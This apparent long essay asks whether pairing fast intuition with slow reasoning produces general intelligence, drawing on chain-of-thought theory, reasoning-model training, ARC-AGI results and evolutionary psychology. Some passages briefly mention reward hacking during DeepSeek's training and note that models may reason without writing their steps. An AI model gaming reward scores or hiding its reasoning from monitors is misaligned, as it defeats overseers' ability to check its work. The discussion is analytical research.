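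This before-and-after comparison mixes two changes, because the model learned to write both more steps and better ones. A 2026 comparison separates them better because it used the same model throughout. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter, mainly because it could still use its earlier reasoning. Models have also moved on to much harder mathematics than the AIME, including the top tier of FrontierMath.

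The training works best where a program can check the answers. R1-Zero was weak at general writing and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and used other neural networks to score how helpful the answers were. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because with more steps the model could learn to get high scores without improving. It is harder to train a model to think slowly about a task such as writing a eulogy, because nobody has an automatic check for whether a eulogy is good.

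The written steps are also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, correct answers often followed invalid steps, especially on harder problems. Nobody was monitoring the models or putting pressure on what they wrote, so there was no incentive to hide reasoning. This suggests that some of the work happens inside the network and does not appear in the written steps.

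### What written steps make possible

There is a mathematical reason to expect written steps to help. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to wait for a later layer. For some problems, the chain of dependent calculations grows with the length of the input.

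In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a puzzle like tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups. Given a list of shuffles, the solver has to say where the ball ends up, and the easy way is to follow it through one shuffle at a time. Without written steps, the networks were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than picking one of the five places at random. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle solved the puzzle well.

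Li and colleagues tested whether the networks with written steps did better just because the steps gave them more information in training. They trained other networks to predict the arrangement after every shuffle but did not let them read their own predictions. These networks had the same information and still failed, so the advantage came from being able to use each result in the next calculation.

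This also helps explain an earlier finding that Li and colleagues cite, that a model does no better if it writes a row of dots as long as its reasoning would have been. The dots give the model more passes, but they don't carry results from one pass to the next.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of chain-of-thought steps affects what a transformer can do. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of computing steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. Examples include sorting a list and checking whether a network of one-way streets connects one place to another.

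| Written steps | Number for an input of 1,000 tokens | What an idealised transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that suit a fixed number of parallel stages |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Also any problem of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 if the power is 2 | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, and no others |

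Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a specific problem that a logarithmic number of reasoning steps would help solve. So in theory, a little extra reasoning adds almost nothing on long inputs, but a lot of it helps greatly.

Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate an ordinary computer by writing down one operation at a time. The network has nowhere to store the computer's whole memory, but it can read back over everything it has written. To find what a memory location contains, it looks for the last time the computer wrote there. If there is no limit on the number of steps, some idealised transformers can imitate any Turing machine, though this ability doesn't make a machine intelligent.

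The claim that transformers *need* the steps depends on an unproved assumption. Without written steps, a standard transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of parts. Most researchers believe the cup puzzle is outside this class. But according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

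These results apply as inputs grow without limit, so they don't show that a single pass will fail on any particular input. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles would take about 10 rounds and a million about 20, which a network with many layers might manage. Models of 2026 do more of their reasoning without writing it down, an ability that improves with pretraining, according to Wang and colleagues (2026) in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*.

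The positive results show only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them, and they assume somewhat simplified or modified transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta see connecting the theorems to the behaviour of real models as a central challenge. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical, since squaring even a modest input length soon gives millions of steps.

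Even so, if the assumption about TC⁰ is right, slow processing both improves the answers of fast processing and lets the same network solve problems that it could not solve at every input length in one pass, however well it was trained.

### Turning slow results into fast ones

Throughout its training, AlphaGo Zero turns slow thinking into fast thinking: its network learns to predict in one pass what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. Anthony and colleagues point out that this kind of training makes progress only if the search plays better than the network. The new network must also play nearly as well as the search it imitates, or most of the improvement is lost.

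Companies use a related method, called distillation, with language models. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on text that R1 had written. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that these models did better than they would have with R1's reinforcement learning, and that two of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini in coding and mathematical reasoning. Distillation saves a lot of computation, but unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, it does not turn a slow method into a fast one, because the smaller models still write out their steps as R1 does.

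Not all slow reasoning can become fast judgement. Booch and colleagues say that complicated arithmetic never becomes automatic for people, except perhaps for a mathematical genius. The theory of transformers suggests a similar limit for machines. A network can learn the answers to common or short versions of the cup puzzle, but if the assumption about TC⁰ is right, no fixed network can learn to answer every version in one pass. AlphaGo Zero's network stayed more than 2,000 points behind the full program after learning from 29 million games. This is consistent with a limit, although a larger network or longer training might have narrowed the gap.

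### Deciding when to think longer

A system that can think slowly also has to decide when doing so is worth the extra time and money. Roitman estimates that a language model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds to make a simple decision, such as whether an email is spam, while a specialised fast model can do it in 10 to 70 milliseconds. The language model can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

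A common solution is to let the fast model answer when it is confident and pass everything else to the slow one. If a slow answer takes 100 times as much computation as a fast one, and one case in ten goes to the slow model, the average case takes as much computation as 11 fast answers instead of 100. But the slow model never checks the fast model's confident mistakes, just as people often fail to check their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Roitman therefore stresses calibration, meaning that a model that is 90 percent confident should be right about 90 percent of the time. Language models are known to be poorly calibrated when they state their confidence in words.

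Booch and colleagues suggest other times to switch to slow processing, such as when the fast part finds no answer, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone will want an explanation. Members of the group later built these ideas into a design called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". In SOFAI, fast solvers propose an answer, and a separate part of the system decides whether to accept it or run a slow solver.

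Booch and colleagues also ask whether machines should copy a limitation of human slow thinking, which can handle only one difficult problem at a time. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each competition problem, which suggests that machines don't have to. A person would have to make those attempts one after another, but a computer can make them all at once and then choose the most common answer.

*DSADF* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a record of past performance to choose between a fast agent and a slow model. The system plays video games such as Crafter, in which a player has to gather resources and survive. The slow model, which processes images and text, breaks a long task into short ones, such as attacking a cow. A memory stores how well the fast agent has learned each kind of short task. The fast agent does the ones it is good at, and the slow model handles the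 unfamiliar ones. The researchers report better results on familiar and new tasks. The design resembles De Neys's account of human thinking, in which people have to deliberate when a problem prompts no intuition.

In the leading language models of 2026, a single network often handles both fast judgement and slow reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's models called adaptive thinking. Developers choose a general level of effort, and the model determines for each request whether to reason before answering and for how long. This is convenient, but the effort levels are coarse, and developers can't predict exactly when the model will reason first.

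## Whether combining fast and slow processing yields general intelligence

Search made AlphaGo Zero far stronger at Go, and written reasoning lets language models solve problems they would otherwise get wrong. Whether combining fast and slow processing also makes a machine general is a separate question. The combination could be sufficient for general intelligence, necessary for it, or merely helpful.

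### Who claims what

In a 2025 talk, François Chollet concluded that AGI requires two types of abstraction, according to a machine-written summary by Summify. The first type, as The Decoder reported, recognises things by measurable resemblance, as when someone sees at a glance that an animal is a cat. The second recognises that things have the same structure even if they look different. For example, a line of people at a bakery and a list of documents waiting for a printer both follow the rule of first come, first served. Chollet thinks deep learning is good at the first type and often poor at the second.

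In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) had already argued that deep learning would not be enough to beat the ARC puzzles. They wanted to combine it with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that solves the problem. This search can be very slow because there are so many possible programs. If a program has ten steps and each step can be any of 50 instructions, there are about 98 million billion possibilities, and checking a billion a second would take about three years. If a neural network could narrow each step to the three most likely instructions, only 59,049 programs would remain.

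Chollet's distinction concerns what a mind recognises rather than how long it takes, so it doesn't quite match the one between fast and slow processing. An experienced programmer, for example, can see at once that two programs have the same structure. Evidence about fast and slow processing is therefore only partly relevant to his claim.

Yoshua Bengio gave a talk in 2019 about moving from "System 1" to "System 2" deep learning. He wanted neural networks themselves to learn to reason, without a separate program for logic. Booch and colleagues cite his earlier conjecture that a system has to get from raw data to a few sparsely connected concepts. They themselves conjecture only that building machines on theories of human thought will "possibly" give them some human capabilities, such as adaptability and common sense.

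LeCun proposed a similar combination in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In Mode 1, a machine goes straight from perception to action. In Mode 2, it uses a model of the world to predict the results of several possible actions, then picks the best one. This proposal is consistent with LeCun's view that general intelligence doesn't exist, because he offers it as a way for machines to learn and plan as animals and people do, and planning can help even a specialised animal.

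None of these researchers says that combining fast and slow processing is sufficient for general intelligence, although the slogan that generality comes from joining fast and slow thought suggests it. The combination almost certainly helps with some tasks. ARC Prize (2025) verified a system from the company Poetiq that makes Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, but also the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

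### AlphaZero and the source of breadth

AlphaZero shows that combining fast and slow processing is not enough to produce general intelligence. It combines a fast network with a slow search and plays chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go better than any human. But it needed a separately trained network for each game, and each network can play only the game it was trained on.

A defender could answer that AlphaZero's training method is broader than any network it produces. Chollet likewise attributes intelligence to the learning system and skill to the finished program. The same method learned three games, which is a real form of generality. But it needs exact rules, a huge number of practice games and a clear result at the end of each, and few jobs provide these.

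The extra breadth of language models must therefore have another source, and training data is the obvious candidate. The chatbots of 2023 could already discuss almost any topic, before companies had trained models to reason at length. They could write out some steps if a user asked, but their breadth didn't depend on it.

This suggests a better version of the claim, that combining fast and slow processing is enough for general intelligence if the fast processing is broad. A network trained on a wide range of text can suggest sensible next steps in law, cookery or chemistry, and slow reasoning can then build on them. AlphaZero is not generally intelligent because its networks evaluate only board positions.

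The revised claim fits the evidence better, but it implies that most of the breadth comes from the fast part. ARC Prize's analysis of 2025 supports this. It found that reasoning systems could reliably automate a task if the underlying model's training covered the subject well enough and there was a way to check the answers. Reasoning also let models adapt to tasks further from what they had learned, but only within subjects their training had covered broadly.

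ARC Prize contrasts this with human reasoning, which it describes as not bound to knowledge. That overstates the difference, which is probably one of degree, since people find the four-card selection task much easier when it is about drinking ages than when it is about letters and numbers.

Slow processing could supply the breadth in principle. A search through every possible program would eventually find any computable rule, including rules unlike anything in the training data. In practice, such a search needs a network to guide it toward promising programs, and what the network has learned limits the range of programs it can suggest.

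Even the revised claim fails under some definitions of AGI. GPT-5 had broad knowledge and could reason at length, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A new employee with that weakness might reason very well all day but have to relearn the job the next morning. Under a definition that requires only good performance at most paid work, a broad fast part and a slow part might be enough, provided someone supplies the missing memories.

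### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A system can also have fast and slow parts but succeed for other reasons. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HRM, a small network with two modules, which it compares to brain regions that work at different speeds. The slow module is meant to plan, and the fast one to work out details. The paper describes HRM as an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems".

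HRM reasons by updating its modules' states, which are large sets of numbers, instead of writing out its steps. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates its own once. After two of these cycles, the model produces an answer. It can then start another round from its current states to try to improve the answer, for up to 16 rounds.

With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM solved 40.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger reasoning model, solved 34.5 percent.

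ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for such a small model. The researchers then changed one part of HRM at a time and tested it on the public puzzles. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about 5 points of HRM's. With only one round, the two did equally well. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain some of the gap.

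Repetition mattered much more. A second round, which lets the model refine its answer once, raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the one-round score.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and made the fast one bigger. The simplified model did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in less than half the time.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design further with the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses one small network for both jobs. This model solved 87.4 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 82.4 percent for a version with two networks and 55 percent for HRM. A version with 7 million parameters solved 44.6 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

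The Tiny Recursive Model did benefit from one division. It stores its current answer in one state and its working in another, much as a person solving a Sudoku has the grid and pencil notes in the margin. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two states, the model's score on the Sudokus fell to 71.9 percent. Splitting the working into several states also made the model worse. Although separating the answer from the working helped, one network could update both.

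*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared networks of about the same size on 500 hard Sudokus. A transformer that repeatedly refined a single state solved 51.4 percent, slightly more than HRM, while one that made a single pass never solved more than 0.4 percent. The 51.4 percent is the best of several scores from different points in training. A later score was only 25.4 percent, though still far above 0.4 percent.

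Rodrigues and Kang also swapped states between puzzles while HRM was working on them. In Sudoku, replacing the slow module's state with its state from another puzzle pulled the answer towards that puzzle, while swapping the fast module's state had little effect. In mazes, the fast module carried the developing route, and swapping its state cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. The slow module therefore doesn't always do the planning, although HRM's designers intended it to.

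It is less clear what repetition contributes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM usually stays stuck on a hard Sudoku for many rounds instead of improving steadily, then suddenly gets the whole grid right or never does. It could also fail a Sudoku with just one empty cell, which no person who could reason through the hard ones would do. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM seems to be guessing, with each round giving it another chance. They raised its score from 55 to 96.9 percent by also training it on easier puzzles and having it make more varied guesses.

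These models are also narrow. HRM receives a code that identifies each ARC puzzle and can attempt only puzzles whose codes appeared in its training data. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. These models are a second counterexample to the claim that combining fast and slow processing is enough to produce general intelligence, and a useful one because ARC puzzles are supposed to measure progress towards it.

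### What reasoning training adds

Language models have the broad fast processing that these small networks lack. Training them to reason could make them more general if it gave them new abilities. But if it only made them use their existing abilities more reliably, their breadth would still come from the earlier training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, the method used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

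Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 10 percent of its attempts and the other in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 90 percent of its attempts but never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | Over 99% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable, but the base model can find more solutions. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

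Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved only occasionally, and on 24 of them at least one attempt reached the answer by correct reasoning. They conclude that the training they studied did not give models new ways to reason, but they limit this conclusion to current methods. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning can add abilities.

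Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is not much use unless someone can recognise the right answer, so a model that solves it on the first attempt has a skill that a model needing 256 attempts lacks. More importantly, the base models also wrote out their reasoning. The experiment therefore compares slow processing before and after training, and doesn't show that slow processing itself adds nothing. The cup-shuffling puzzle is better evidence on that point, because small transformers solved it only with written steps.

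Later experiments have supported both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a larger model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

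*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the clearest result on the other side. A model could not fully solve any of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after several stages of reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent whose best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. This is weaker evidence, because base models in the earlier experiments often needed many more than sixteen attempts to catch up.

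*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a good explanation of the conflict. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities only when earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Similarly, practising long division makes a pupil who already knows it more reliable without teaching a new skill, and calculus exercises teach nothing to a pupil who can't yet add. Yue and colleagues mostly used mathematics and programming, which the models had already seen a lot of.

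"More reliable" may also be too simple a description of what training does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave a small model 120 competition problems. It solved 10 percent on average in a single attempt, and 19.3 percent after reinforcement learning. They also had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4 percent.

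Making the untrained model favour its most likely answers more strongly did not produce this gain. Forcing it to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2 percent. So the untrained model could do most of the reasoning, but it missed a few important choices about how to start and where to go next. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4 percent. The mixture could therefore keep much of the trained model's accuracy while trying a wider range of solutions.

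Most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the leading models of 2026. Training could also take a model's abilities a long way by extending them repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and became better at Go than any human. But the rules of Go determine who has won each game, and many of the tasks in a broad definition of AGI have no such check.

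### GPT-6 Astra with more and less reasoning

OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning Astra does, and ARC Prize tested the model on the ARC-AGI-3 games at six reasoning settings. ARC Prize used both the standard interface, which keeps only Astra's own notes, and OpenAI's adapter, which also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard interface | OpenAI's adapter |
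|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning effort raised scores a great deal on the standard interface, but the adapter raised them more. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7 percent with maximum effort on the standard interface. The adapter added between 36 and 81 points, depending on the setting. Extra effort made little difference with the adapter, though a score of 96.7 percent left little room to improve.

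This suggests that keeping earlier results mattered more in these games than thinking longer before each move. But ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately. With no reasoning effort, Astra presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that setting may have come from how the adapter handles the history.

Astra also scored higher at "none" than at "low" on the standard interface, 35.2 percent versus 17.5 percent, and ARC Prize does not explain why. At "low", Astra may have done some of its working in hidden reasoning, which that interface discarded, while at "none" it put more into the notes it could keep. Without repeated runs, the difference could also be chance. Either way, Astra's processing at "none" was not purely fast, because it still wrote notes and reread them on later moves.

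Astra's notes are relevant to Chollet's claim. Astra recorded the rules of a game, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it invented. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols.

This looks much like the combination Knoop and Chollet wanted, in which a neural network proposes programs and then checks them. It could also count against their view, since deep learning produced the network that wrote the programs, and nobody had to add a separate program synthesis system. ARC Prize's 2025 analysis treats a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language. On that reading, nearly every reasoning model already combines deep learning with program synthesis, so it is hard to say what result would show that the combination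 was not needed.

### Whether slow processing is necessary

Slow processing helped HRM most during training. ARC Prize found that training with up to 16 rounds raised the model's score after a single round by more than 15 points. Further rounds during the test added much less. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, HRM had learned to produce quickly some of the answers that had once required slower processing.

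The boundary between fast and slow processing also depends partly on how steps are counted. Each of HRM's 16 rounds uses its small networks six times, and each network has four layers, so a full run passes through 16 × 6 × 4 = 384 layers. A single network with 384 layers, some of them copies of one another, could do the same calculation in one pass. Ge and colleagues therefore ask whether HRM is just a very deep network. They found that a well-trained version could solve some Sudokus in only two to four rounds.

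A better test of slow processing is whether a system can spend more computation on harder problems. HRM has a mechanism for this that learns when to stop, which Wang and colleagues compare to thinking fast and slow. But Ge and colleagues found that the published program almost always ran the maximum number of rounds when tested, even on easy puzzles. So the part of HRM that most resembles Kahneman's theory contributed little to its answers in those tests.

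The cup puzzle gives a stronger reason to think that slow processing is necessary, since probably no fixed transformer can handle every number of shuffles in one pass. However, most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, who can't follow a million shuffles in their heads either. For tasks of limited length, a deep enough network might need only one pass. Such a network would waste most of its layers on easy questions. That is a reason to build in slow processing, but it doesn't make slow processing necessary.

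Some tasks require many steps however good the network is. A player who doesn't know what a button does has to press it and remember what happens. Astra did this very well with the adapter and no extra reasoning effort. Such tasks require a sequence of actions and somewhere to store the results, and a machine could have both without a separate faculty for deliberation.

Fast processing is also necessary only in a practical sense. A machine with unlimited time could try one program after another without any intuition, but checking just the ten-step programs in the earlier example would take three years. Checking twelve-step programs would take about 7,700 years.

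## Whether human intelligence is specialised to survival needs

LeCun's view that people only seem general rests on an argument about evolution, which Goldfeder and colleagues set out in full. They write that evolution made people good at what survival in the physical world required, but "completely incapable of performing tasks outside this narrow range". Human intelligence could also be specialised in other ways, such as to whatever each person practises. Evidence that people have narrow skills therefore doesn't by itself show that survival needs narrowed those skills.

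### Moravec's paradox and chess

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, climbing stairs and thinking about abstract questions. The second is that humanity as a whole can produce a specialist in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reply that the average adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, and that even specialists reach a high level only in tasks for which evolution prepared us. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is weak at chess compared with chess programs. They add that some animals have skills that people lack, such as finding their way by echoes.

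They also rely on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Algebra feels harder than walking across a cluttered room, but computers could do algebra long before robots could cross the room. The usual explanation is that our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve good vision and movement, and far less time to evolve abstract reasoning. People don't notice how much evolution helps them walk, so they underestimate how difficult walking is.

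This is good evidence that what feels easy to us is a poor guide to what is simple. It shows only that people have less built-in help with algebra, not that they can't do it. Chess was also hard for machines at first. The Decoder reports that LeCun recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicting in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best player within ten years. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

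Losing to machines at chess is also weak evidence that evolution did not prepare us for chess, because machines beat us at survival skills too. A phone can navigate better than most people, and a car can outrun anyone. A better test is whether people learn the skills their ancestors needed more easily than other skills. In some cases they clearly do, as when children learn to speak without lessons but mostly need years of teaching to read well.

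### The modular mind

Evolutionary psychologists developed a fuller version of the argument decades earlier. In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) argued for modularity, the view that the mind contains many special-purpose mechanisms, called modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly. Our ancestors were hunter-gatherers for over 99 percent of the time since the human genus appeared. Cosmides thinks the 10,000 years since farming began are too short for much further evolution, so our modules should still suit the hunter-gatherer way of life.

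Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, explain why evolution would favour modules. Our ancestors' problems, such as avoiding predators, finding food and choosing mates, were a tiny and unusual sample of all possible problems. A mechanism for one kind of problem can rely on facts that hold only for that kind, whereas a method that assumes nothing about its subject has too many possibilities to consider. For example, an animal that treats every rustle in the grass as a predator will usually be wrong, but will live longer than one that stops to weigh the alternatives.

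They accept that the mind has a few general-purpose tools as well as modules, but they think these tools are weak. As evidence, they point out that computers can apply logic and statistics to any subject much faster than people can, yet this had not made computers intelligent. That argument was fair in 2010, but it is weaker now that language models with no evolved modules can write programs and discuss law. However, these models learned from text written by people, who may have such modules.

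### The selection task and cheating

The main experimental evidence for modularity comes from the Wason selection task, a four-card puzzle. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students solved it. According to Cosmides and colleagues, only 5 to 30 percent of people succeed when the rule describes something, even if it is an everyday rule such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice".

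But 65 to 80 percent succeed when the rule is part of a bargain and breaking it means cheating. They do equally well with unfamiliar bargains, such as getting cassava root in return for having one's face tattooed. Researchers have found the same pattern in every culture they have tested, including the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon. Children can detect cheats by the age of three or four.

Cosmides and colleagues explain this with a module for detecting cheats. Trading favours can evolve only if people can avoid partners who take and never give. Suppose a parent says, "If you mow the lawn, you get the car." To find cheats, the parent should check anyone who took the car and anyone who didn't mow. To test whether the rule is false, the parent should check anyone who mowed and anyone who didn't get the car, because the rule is false only if someone mowed and did not get the car. In experiments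 with rules like this, people looked for cheats and got the logic wrong, so the module does not simply make people more logical.

Other psychologists have proposed less specialised explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak suggested in 1985 that people learn a general way of reasoning about permission, which covers any rule of the form "if you do this, you must first do that". *A cheater-detection module?* similarly points out that people usually fail with "if P, then Q" but succeed with "if P, then *must* Q". The two tasks differ because people have to check whether a descriptive rule is true, whereas they can take a "must" rule for granted and look for someone who broke it.

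If Cheng and Holyoak are right, all permission rules should be about equally easy. Cosmides and colleagues tested this by changing small details of the rules or the stories around them. In one set, members of a tribe had to tie red volcanic rock around an ankle before doing something. In another, an assistant at the Sears department store checked paperwork. In the third, only residents of a town could attend its excellent school, and participants had to check the work of volunteers who assigned the places.

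| Rule | Situation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the rock to go out at night | Something students enjoy | 80% |
| Wear the rock to stay home | No particular benefit | 52% |
| Wear the rock to take out the garbage | A chore | 44% |
| Wear the rock to take out the garbage | A dangerous chore, and the rock gives protection | 72% |
| Get a manager's approval for sales over $30 | Customers might not pay | 72% |
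| Get a manager's signature on blue inventory forms | No obvious benefit | 48% |
| File blue inventory forms in the right place | No obvious benefit | 32% |
| Only residents may attend the school | Volunteers may cheat for their own children | 68% |
| Only residents may attend the school | Volunteers may break the rule to cause trouble | 45% |
| Only residents may attend the school | Volunteers may make innocent mistakes | 27% |

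Only 25 to 34 people saw each version, so the individual comparisons are not very precise, but the overall pattern is hard to explain if people reason about all permissions in the same way. The high score for the dangerous chore fits another proposal by Cosmides and colleagues, that people have a separate module for precautions. But the word "must" may help a little by itself, because people did somewhat better on most of the rules that involved neither cheating nor danger than they usually do on descriptive rules.

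Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people choose whichever cards seem most relevant, given how they understand the rule. A story about cheating makes the cards that could reveal a cheat stand out, but other stories could do the same for other cards. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) defended specialised systems for bargains and hazards, arguing that people need them to interpret such stories. They may be right, but their argument makes the two theories hard to tell apart with this task.

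These experiments also can't show whether the ability is innate. Cosmides acknowledged in 1989 that the experiments did not test how it develops. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that subject matter affects language models' reasoning too, although they may have learned this from human writing. Even if people have a module for detecting cheats, that would not show that the whole mind is specialised.

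### General intelligence as an adaptation to novelty

General intelligence is hard to reconcile with a modular view of the mind because it seems to help with every kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby tried to explain it in 2002 by distinguishing "dedicated" intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational" intelligence, which deals with new ones. They suggested that many narrow modules can work together to handle a wide range of problems. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), Kanazawa objects that they never explain how the modules would do this.

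Kanazawa proposes instead that general intelligence is itself a module, which evolved to deal with novelty. Our ancestors' lives hardly changed from one generation to the next, so instinct could solve most of their problems. But occasionally lightning set fire to the bush near the camp, or a flood separated someone from the group, and anyone who could work out what to do was more likely to survive. Such events were rare, so general intelligence was not very important then. It matters in almost everything now only because we live among computers, cars and other things our ancestors never saw.

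Kanazawa's theory implies that intelligent people should be better at solving new kinds of problems, but no better at ancient ones, such as finding a mate or spotting a cheat. He illustrates this with an interview in which Stephen Hawking told Larry King that women puzzled him most.

*General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 112 students at a selective English college. The students answered 70 questions based on the selection task, with four seconds to judge each card. Some rules were about bargains, some were about physical danger, and some were arbitrary, such as "if the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container". Kanazawa's theory predicts that intelligence helps only with the arbitrary rules.

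More intelligent people did better on all three kinds of rule. The correlation between intelligence and accuracy was 0.25 for arbitrary rules, 0.36 for precautions and 0.44 for bargains. The test of arbitrary rules was the least reliable, which lowers its correlation. Correcting for each reasoning test's reliability raises the correlations to about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.51, so their order stays the same. Earlier studies had mixed results, and one found a weaker link with intelligence when the rules were not arbitrary. But Kaufman and colleagues used many more questions than most earlier researchers, and their results count strongly against Kanazawa's prediction, at least for this task.

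These findings are not evidence against modules, however. The students as a group were still much better at reasoning about bargains and precautions than about arbitrary rules, as Cosmides would predict. A module that everyone has to the same degree would raise everyone's score without affecting who scores highest. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that modules and general abilities work together.

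They also question why general intelligence would evolve only for rare events. Our ancestors lived in increasingly large groups with complicated customs, and instinct may often have failed them even in familiar matters. Choosing an ally is an ancient problem, for example, but every possible ally has a different history. Natural selection could therefore have favoured a general ability to work out causes and effects. This explanation seems more plausible than Kanazawa's, because complicated situations are much more common than floods and fires. It also means an ability can evolve for survival and still be useful for almost anything.

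### General ability in other animals

If minds consisted only of separate modules, each species would probably have a different set of strengths, depending on its way of life. A monkey that cracks nuts might be good with tools but no better than other monkeys at deceiving rivals. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) looked for such patterns in 62 primate species. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of tool use, new behaviour, learning from others and getting at hidden food, and took figures on deception from an earlier collection.

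Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.74. A single component accounted for 65 percent of the variance. Species that scored high on this component also tended to have larger brains and do better on laboratory learning tests. Apes had the highest average, but capuchins, macaques and baboons also scored well. Reader and colleagues conclude that high general intelligence evolved independently at least four times, and that their results do not support the idea of a wholly modular mind.

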